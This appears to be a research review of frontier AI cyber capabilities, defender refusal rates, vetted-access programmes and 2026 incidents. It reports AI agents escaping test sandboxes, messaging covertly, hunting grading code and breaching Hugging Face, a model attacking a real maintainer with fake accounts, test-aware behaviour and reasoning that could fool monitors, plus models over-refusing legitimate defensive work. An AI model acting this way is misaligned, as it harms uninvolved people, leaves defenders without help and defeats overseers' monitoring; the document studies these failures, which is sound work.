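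Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was much less certain. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, soon after Anthropic's partners received the model. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. As with Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the stronger model stands out at exploiting flaws, which the weaker models were already good at finding.

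In the review, Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, from the much stronger version that partners received. Such a large gain within one model's development suggests that much of the model's cyber ability came from the later stages of training, as Millidge supposed. It is unclear whether those stages included practice at attacks or only more practice at long coding tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the clearest improvement in attacks with many steps, which is consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy but also with direct training on attacks.

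On balance, general improvement is enough to explain most of what Mythos Preview could do, though direct training on cyber tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic could settle the question by training two copies of one model, one with cyber tasks and one without, and publishing both sets of scores.

### Removing security knowledge

Researchers have run experiments closer to that design by limiting what smaller models know. They can filter the data before training, or train a model further to try to erase what it knows, which is called unlearning.

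The standard early test of unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and over half concern cybersecurity. The team's unlearning method lowered one seven-billion-parameter model's score on the cyber questions from about 44% to about 28%, where guessing would get 25%. The model's score on a broad general knowledge test fell by only about a point. But the method also removed basic security knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do, and the model did much worse on introductory computer security questions.

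A low WMDP score means a model no longer recalls certain facts. Recall of those facts was a reasonable proxy for danger in 2024, but current models can find many flaws by analyzing the program itself. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. To find it, the model had to understand how the system tracks missing network data and how computers compare very large numbers. Nobody had published the flaw, so the model can't have remembered it, and filtering out security writing would not have removed the programming knowledge needed to find it.

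Results specific to cybersecurity have come mostly from small models. The ones in Roland and colleagues' comparison, described in the first section, are far too weak to exploit real software. *Deep Ignorance* found a durable effect from filtering, but in biology, where a developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at most other work. In security, much of what an attacker needs is in bug reports, patches, operating-system manuals and source code, and a model trained without any of these would be a poor programmer.

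Other researchers proposed in 2026 filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This lets developers remove material more precisely, but they still have to decide which tokens to remove. Knowledge that a developer removes after training often returns with modest further training, and is generally easier to bring back than knowledge the model never learned is to add.

### What separation costs defenders

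Skill at finding flaws has so far come with general coding skill. Opus 5 improved at both, reaching the level of Anthropic's best model, and a developer that wanted to prevent this would probably have to accept a model that is worse at coding. The ability to complete exploits seems partly separable, since Opus 5 leads at coding but trails at exploits. The separation looks temporary, though, because a model without deliberate cyber training took only about three and a half months to match Mythos Preview on one of the hardest exploit tests. Leaving cyber tasks out of training may delay this ability by some months, which is useful if defenders use the time to patch flaws.

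This split is better for defenders than the reverse. They keep a model that finds and repairs flaws, and they often don't need an exploit to know that a flaw is real. For example, all 112 memory errors that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were genuine, because a standard tool can confirm this kind of error from the crash alone.

A team with hundreds of crash reports and a model that can't finish an exploit gets less help deciding which flaws matter and has to make more of those judgements by hand. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better prioritisation, and attributed the fewer false alarms partly to its skill at exploits. Two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose what to fix.

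Most customers wouldn't notice the missing skill, because Anthropic's filters already stop Opus 5 from writing exploits. The filters also block penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, but allow searches for flaws in source code. The filters, rather than the training, therefore leave a hospital checking a device without its source code worse off than a company checking its own software. Anthropic expects the filters to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

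The training choice matters when a filter fails or when Anthropic lifts it. Outside testers spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past Opus 5's safeguards, and completed one of the harmful sample tasks. The benefit of the training choice is that anyone who does get past them has a model that is weaker at exploits than Mythos 5. The drawback is that professional testers whom Anthropic has vetted get the same weaker model, even with the filter off. Anthropic has responded by offering vetted organisations a stronger model, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2, but this doesn't help testers who have clearance for Opus 5 and not for a Mythos model.

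## Comparisons of released models trained to refuse less

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, published in August 2026, reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI has responded by retraining some models to refuse less and offering them to vetted users. It tested these models alongside a general model, with and without filters, which helps show how many refusals came from the filter and how many from training.

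### Legitimate work that models refuse

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic investigation. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that most organisations couldn't have switched at short notice, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their model refuses and plan for refusals.

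In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused requests in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

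The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused none of the requests about log analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The highest rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into.

The models also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission scored 0.57, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. Rather than simply reacting to certain words, the models seem to have learned to avoid anything close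 in meaning to a harmful request, including much of a defender's work.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded requests to remove these mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%, so riskier tasks don't fully explain the difference. They suggest that a claim of permission marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust it because attackers make the same claim. They also report a 50.0% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, but their other percentages imply that this figure comes from only about ten conversations.

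The 12.2% probably overstates outright refusals, because Campbell and colleagues also counted answers too generic to act on. It is also a poor guide to current models, since all three models tested date from 2024. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company began safety training specific to cybersecurity only with the later GPT‑5.2.

### From GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber

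OpenAI added further safeguards with GPT‑5.3‑Codex and GPT‑5.4, then began releasing versions of its models with some of that caution trained back out.

| Model | Released | What OpenAI trained it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑5.4‑Cyber | April 2026 | Fewer refusals of legitimate security work, and additional cyber capabilities |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, preview | May 2026 | Mainly fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, full version | June 2026 | Fewer refusals and more skill |
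| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | August 2026 | More skill at specialised tasks such as developing exploits, and fewer refusals of high-risk dual-use requests |

OpenAI's example of a new capability in GPT‑5.4‑Cyber was analysing compiled programs without their source code. The model may have learned to do this, or may only have stopped refusing to. In May, OpenAI listed the same task among those that the ordinary GPT‑5.5 would do for vetted users with relaxed filters, which suggests that the change came at least partly from refusing less.

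The GPT‑5.5‑Cyber preview comes closer to changing only the model's willingness to help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* explains that the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT‑5.5 on every cyber test.

The full version was also meant to be more skilled. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT‑5.5, and 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding and demonstrating flaws in complex software. The largest gain was on ExploitGym, where the full version scored 39.5% and GPT‑5.5 scored 25.95%. The June announcement compares the full version only with GPT‑5.5. A comparison with the preview would have helped isolate the effect of the skill training.

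Some of these gains could come from refusing less, because ExploitGym counts a refusal as a failure, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does with capture-the-flag challenges. But refusals probably explain only a small part of the ExploitGym gain. In Wang and colleagues' tests without filters, GPT‑5.4 refused only 4% of the tasks. If GPT‑5.5 refused about as often, a version that never refused and solved all of those tasks would gain four points, far short of the 13.5 that OpenAI reports. Filters can't explain the gain either. GPT‑5.5 had made no progress on ExploitGym with the default filters on, so OpenAI must have relaxed or removed them for it to score 25.95%. The June training therefore seems to have made the model better at developing exploits.

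### What the filter and the retraining each changed

OpenAI released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber in August, along with two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT‑5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained cyber models. To compare these options, OpenAI wrote a test of how often a model carries out advanced requests, such as getting around a login check, gaining extra privileges on a computer or combining several exploits.

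| Model | Access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | General, with system-level safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without those safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol would complete three with the filter on and four with it off, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would complete 190. Removing the filter accounts for 0.5 points of the 93.5-point difference in completion rate, and retraining accounts for the other 93. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was trained from GPT‑5.6 Sol, which refused nearly everything, so the newer starting model can't explain GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's high completion rate.

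The filter may well block most of these requests, but lifting it makes almost no difference if the model then refuses them itself, so this result doesn't show that the filter is weak. To measure the filter's own effect, OpenAI would have to test it on a model that complies with such requests, such as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, and the announcement includes no such result. Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym test came closer, because the filters there stopped a model that would often have complied.

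The filter also matters more for less extreme requests, so lifting it can be enough for one task but make no difference to another. In one of OpenAI's examples from May, the default GPT‑5.5 wouldn't demonstrate a published flaw, but the version for vetted users did so in a test environment. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would then try the exploit on a live system.

The gap between 2.0% and 95.0% is far too large for grading mistakes or an unlucky choice of requests to explain. It is good evidence that retraining removed most refusals of this kind of request. Several things limit what else we can conclude from it:

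- OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the announcement doesn't say how many requests it contains.
- The requests come from a narrow range where the general model refuses almost everything. A test of everyday security work would probably show a much smaller gap.
- The test measures whether a model responds, not whether the response works.
- A model that complied with everything would score 100%. The announcement doesn't pair the test with a set of clearly malicious requests that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber should still refuse.

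A model that is fully willing to do a task can still fail at it often. According to The Hacker News, the security company 1Password found that, on average, only 26.0% of patches written by models such as GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 removed the flaw without materially changing how the application behaved.

Even within exploit development, the completion rate depends on how the task is presented. GPT‑5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue refused 98% of the requests in OpenAI's test, some of which involved developing exploit chains. With the same access, it outperformed GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, which consists entirely of exploit development, so it can't have refused most of those tasks. The difference could arise because a benchmark gives the model a contained environment and a defined target, while a bare request may give it neither.

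The test also doesn't measure most of what defenders complain about. The students in Campbell and colleagues' study had trouble with malware analysis and incident response, which OpenAI counts as Daybreak Blue work. A more useful test for them would compare how often GPT‑5.6 Sol completes such requests with and without the filter. Running the competition's 2,390 requests through all four setups in the table would provide this comparison and show whether a claim of permission still makes refusal more likely.

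### Mixed effects on skill

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber for skill as well as willingness, but it didn't beat GPT‑5.6 Sol at everything.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber compared with GPT‑5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | Better |
| OpenAI's test of unknown flaws | Find new flaws in current open-source code, demonstrate their impact and judge their severity | Better |
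| OpenAI's test of discovery and report writing | Find flaws in a project, demonstrate one and write a good report | Worse |
| ExploitBench, up to 300 turns | Develop flaws in the V8 engine into full exploits, with more protections left on | Worse |
| ExploitBench, up to 600 turns | The same | A smaller gap than at 300 turns |

OpenAI attributes the weaker result on report writing to shorter, less detailed reports. If that is right, the model may be no worse at finding flaws. The missing detail still matters to defenders, because whoever has to fix a flaw must work out what the report leaves out.

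The ExploitBench result may partly reflect how long each model reasons. OpenAI notes that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber tends to reason at greater length and that GPT‑5.6 Sol solves ExploitBench tasks with fewer tokens. A limit on turns would hurt the slower model more, which fits the narrower gap at 600 turns. Longer reasoning could also have helped GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on ExploitGym, so some of its lead there may come from more work on each task rather than greater skill. Comparing the models at equal token use would help settle this. The ExploitGym scores from June and August can't be compared because OpenAI built a new version of the test environment between those dates.

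OpenAI's own risk assessment also suggests a limited change. OpenAI rated both models High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and found that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber had improved on some of the specialised tasks it was directly trained for. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), an independent study, compared open models with versions that other developers had altered to refuse less, and found that reducing refusals alone brought no consistent gain in skill.

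GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's discoveries outside benchmarks don't show what the retraining added. OpenAI used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges, but it doesn't report running GPT‑5.6 Sol on the same software with the same effort. The security company SpecterOps, an early user, says that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. It credits better reasoning but also says that fewer refusals help researchers keep their momentum, so users may not be able to separate the two effects either.

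### Reserving these models for vetted users

OpenAI's main argument for vetting is that the risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. Campbell and colleagues' results support checking users at the account level instead of in the conversation, where a model may treat a claim of permission as a warning sign. Daybreak uses identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations. OpenAI said it would also require hardware security keys on all individual accounts from September 2026. Without that protection, a criminal could use a stolen account to reach the model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests.

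Delaying general access to such a model can also be valuable. In the GPT‑5.6 system card, OpenAI says its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this opportunity for defenders may narrow. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts the same argument for the November successor to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Large vendors can start checking their software before similar models become widely available.

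O'Shei objects that the companies with vetted access depend on open-source projects that have no corporate defence budget. Independent maintainers may face large numbers of automated discoveries without having the tools that produced them. Most of the partners that The Hacker News lists as having early access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber are large companies, including Accenture, Cisco, IBM and PwC.

Vetting also gives developers power over the security industry. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. OpenAI wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear criteria and automated checks to reduce the need for such decisions, but it still writes the criteria. It has also warned that customers using permissive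 models may face limits on arrangements where it keeps no record of what they send. An organisation with strict confidentiality rules could therefore pass every identity check and still be unable to use the model.

Smaller companies face costs as well as vetting. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high prices and shifting rules make consistent access to the most advanced American models nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms. Some of those rules came from the US government, which asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT‑5.6 to a preview. But experts told Axios that companies can defend themselves without the most advanced models, so being left out of Daybreak Red may hurt a small firm less than the complaint suggests.

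OpenAI has tried to reach some of these defenders. Individuals as well as organisations can apply to Daybreak, and the programme's home page, *Daybreak*, advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Security companies can build the models into their products, though their customers don't get direct access. For open-source software, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet, which pays expert researchers to check flaws and patches before they reach a project's maintainers. More than 30 projects, including Python and curl, had committed to it by June, but they are a small part of the software that companies depend on. Patch the Planet addresses O'Shei's concern more directly than a model licence would, since many maintainers have too little time to deal with the reports they already get.

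The case for vetting is strongest for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Few defenders need a model that will attack a live system, and giving one to the wrong person could do serious harm. The case is weaker for the everyday work that Daybreak Blue covers. A small hospital that needs to analyse malware during an attack can't wait for approval, and if it hasn't applied in advance, it gets the filter meant for the general public. Developers could help such defenders by making their default filters better at recognising routine defence, whether or not they keep the most permissive models restricted.

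Vetting a person also doesn't establish which systems that person is allowed to test, or guarantee that an agent they use will stay within scope. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to specify the authorised systems and actions, and to enforce those limits with software permissions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the November model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

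## Incidents and tests of staying within authorised limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far outside their authorised scope during a test and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A few months later, OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within scope.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models that had fewer safeguards than its public models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some that were stuck on their tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board over about five days. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

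Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol and never meant for release, did most of this. GPT‑5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

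Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were still trying to finish their assigned tasks, many of which may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the string that counted as the answer, but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

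Some agents recognised that they were outside their authorised limits. One paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join in.

### What OpenAI blamed on training and on containment

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seems impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It has evidence from training for two of them. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files or grading code became more common, and training reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

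Both trends are consistent with the idea that training taught the behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't report training a second copy of the model without the rewarded cheating or the teamwork for comparison. It says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed".

The containment failures are easier to establish. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for its public models, and the test environment had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant those findings were.

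The two kinds of cause overlap. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, without any retraining. Scores for conduct therefore depend on the setup, as scores for skill do.

METR (2026) investigated the agents' conduct with Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered.

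OpenAI has since changed its training to address these patterns. It is making more use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original permissions during long tasks.

### ExploitGym Honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy system that security teams set up to see who attacks it. ExploitGym Honeypot applies the idea to agents by giving a model the opportunity to attack something outside its authorised scope while it works on an exploit task. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less, left its scope in 5.51% of graded runs. GPT‑6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none once OpenAI added the instructions it uses in deployment.

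The rate fell by a factor of about 79, which is hard to explain by chance. It is less clear how much of the fall came from training on scope, because the models are a generation apart and differ in other ways.

The further drop from 0.07% to zero may be due to chance. A rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,430. If OpenAI graded that many runs with the deployment instructions, and the instructions had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Showing that the instructions helped would take several times as many runs.

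OpenAI also reported that its general model, GPT‑6 Astra, went beyond the authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes these figures from the launch announcement. They probably come from the honeypot test on difficult ExploitGym problems listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If so, they suggest that the choice of problems matters a lot, because GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored 5.51% and GPT‑5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI built it from, scored 48%.

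Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This qualification matters because, if the same incident inspired both a model's training exercises and its test scenario, a perfect score may show only that the model learned to handle that scenario.

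*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, measured the model's skill, so it doesn't establish whether Astra stays within authorised limits. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. This makes staying within those limits more important, since a more skilled agent can do more damage if it exceeds them.

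### Why a rate of 0.07% still matters

Security teams run agents many times, so even a rare failure becomes likely eventually. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs, where p is the chance in each:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.07%, one pass through all 898 ExploitGym tasks would have about a 47% chance of producing at least one failure. A firm that ran 200 such tests a week would expect about seven failures a year, and its chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand. At GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's rate, it would expect about 570 failures a year. The improvement is well worth having, but seven unauthorised attacks on strangers' computers could still put a security firm out of business.

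The calculation is only an illustration, because the honeypot is designed to tempt the model and ordinary work may offer fewer temptations. Runs may also not be independent. At Hugging Face, agents passed discoveries and goals to one another, so when one agent exceeded its authorised limits, others became more likely to do the same. When failures spread like this, the average failure rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

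Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

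UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), written after an incident in the institute's own tests, concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A firm with seven expected failures a year can do the equivalent by enforcing the model's authorised scope with software permissions, as OpenAI advises Daybreak users to do.

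### The UK study of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's incident also took place in July 2026, during a capture-the-flag challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two.

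Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

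During the attack, Mythos 5 described the project's maintainer as a "persona" invented for the exercise. The model would need better information if it honestly believed this, or different training if it would have attacked regardless of whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out which was the case by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

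The researchers started each replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, when it was working from a written summary of its earlier progress, as agents often do on long tasks. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

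Missing information can't fully explain the attacks. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time, but it continued attacking in all 25 replays even when given all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question they were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

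The replays measure whether a model stops an attack it has already begun, not how often it would begin one. A model may also give less weight to a warning in the summary than to the same warning from the user, who normally sets the scope.

### The model's reasons

The researchers also examined the models' stated reasons for believing that the maintainer was fictional. They listed 15 that the evidence didn't support, and Mythos 5 used these more than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. In about a third, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes the conclusion. It sometimes treated the 2026 date as proof that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

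All these errors favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

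If they are right, reading a model's reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard. They cite a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### Lower attack rates and awareness of testing

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common such attacks are. Each model had an authorised target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider, and classified the main reason it gave when it didn't.

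| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
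| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT‑5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT‑5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and GPT‑5.5 mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more skilled model with GPT‑5.5's disposition might have attacked. OpenAI's models did attack more often with each generation, from 0% for GPT‑5.5 to 7% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

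Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also recognised the test far more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models did both much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training.

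Suppose a model never leaves its scope when it recognises a test, but does so in 5% of other runs. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. In real work, the rate will be 5%, provided the model never mistakes that work for a test. A model that leaves its scope in 0.5% of all runs, whether tests or real work, would produce the same test result.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model may attack targets it thinks are fake more readily than real ones. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were still outside the scope it had been given. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that signs of this belief appeared at a rate of 0.76% in the company's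 internal work. A model's belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a bad result.

### Whether good conduct transfers

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good conduct in training to carry over to new situations. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

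Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Astra's honeypot result raises the same worry that a model could learn the test without learning the principle.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), also from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more optimistic account from Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some kinds of training can carry over.

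Mythos 5 could usually say that an attack was wrong when asked directly, but in the replays it didn't act on that judgement in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to questions than to such tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment showed a similar difference between chat-style tests and agent tests.

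Astra's results differ the most, with a reported 0% on OpenAI's measure and 32% in AISI's simulations. The tests had different tasks and seemed artificial to the model to different degrees, so the gap doesn't prove that the training failed to transfer. A better experiment would compare copies of one model with and without the scope training, on tests built by outsiders who hadn't seen the training exercises.

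## Field reports on the models attackers use

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond limits their operators had set. A criminal sets no such limits, so in a deliberate attack a model's skill and willingness matter more than whether it stays within limits. An attacker can misuse a standard hosted model, run an open-weight model as released, or use a model retrained for crime. Most criminals lack the data and expertise to retrain a model. What a hosted or unmodified open-weight model contributes to an attack comes from its developer's training.

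### The rise since September 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software that security firms had designed for authorised practice attacks. They combined it with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

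The officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. The officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

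Training may still have played a part. A model would learn about old, well-documented weaknesses from public text in pre-training, so a general model may know enough for these attacks without special preparation.

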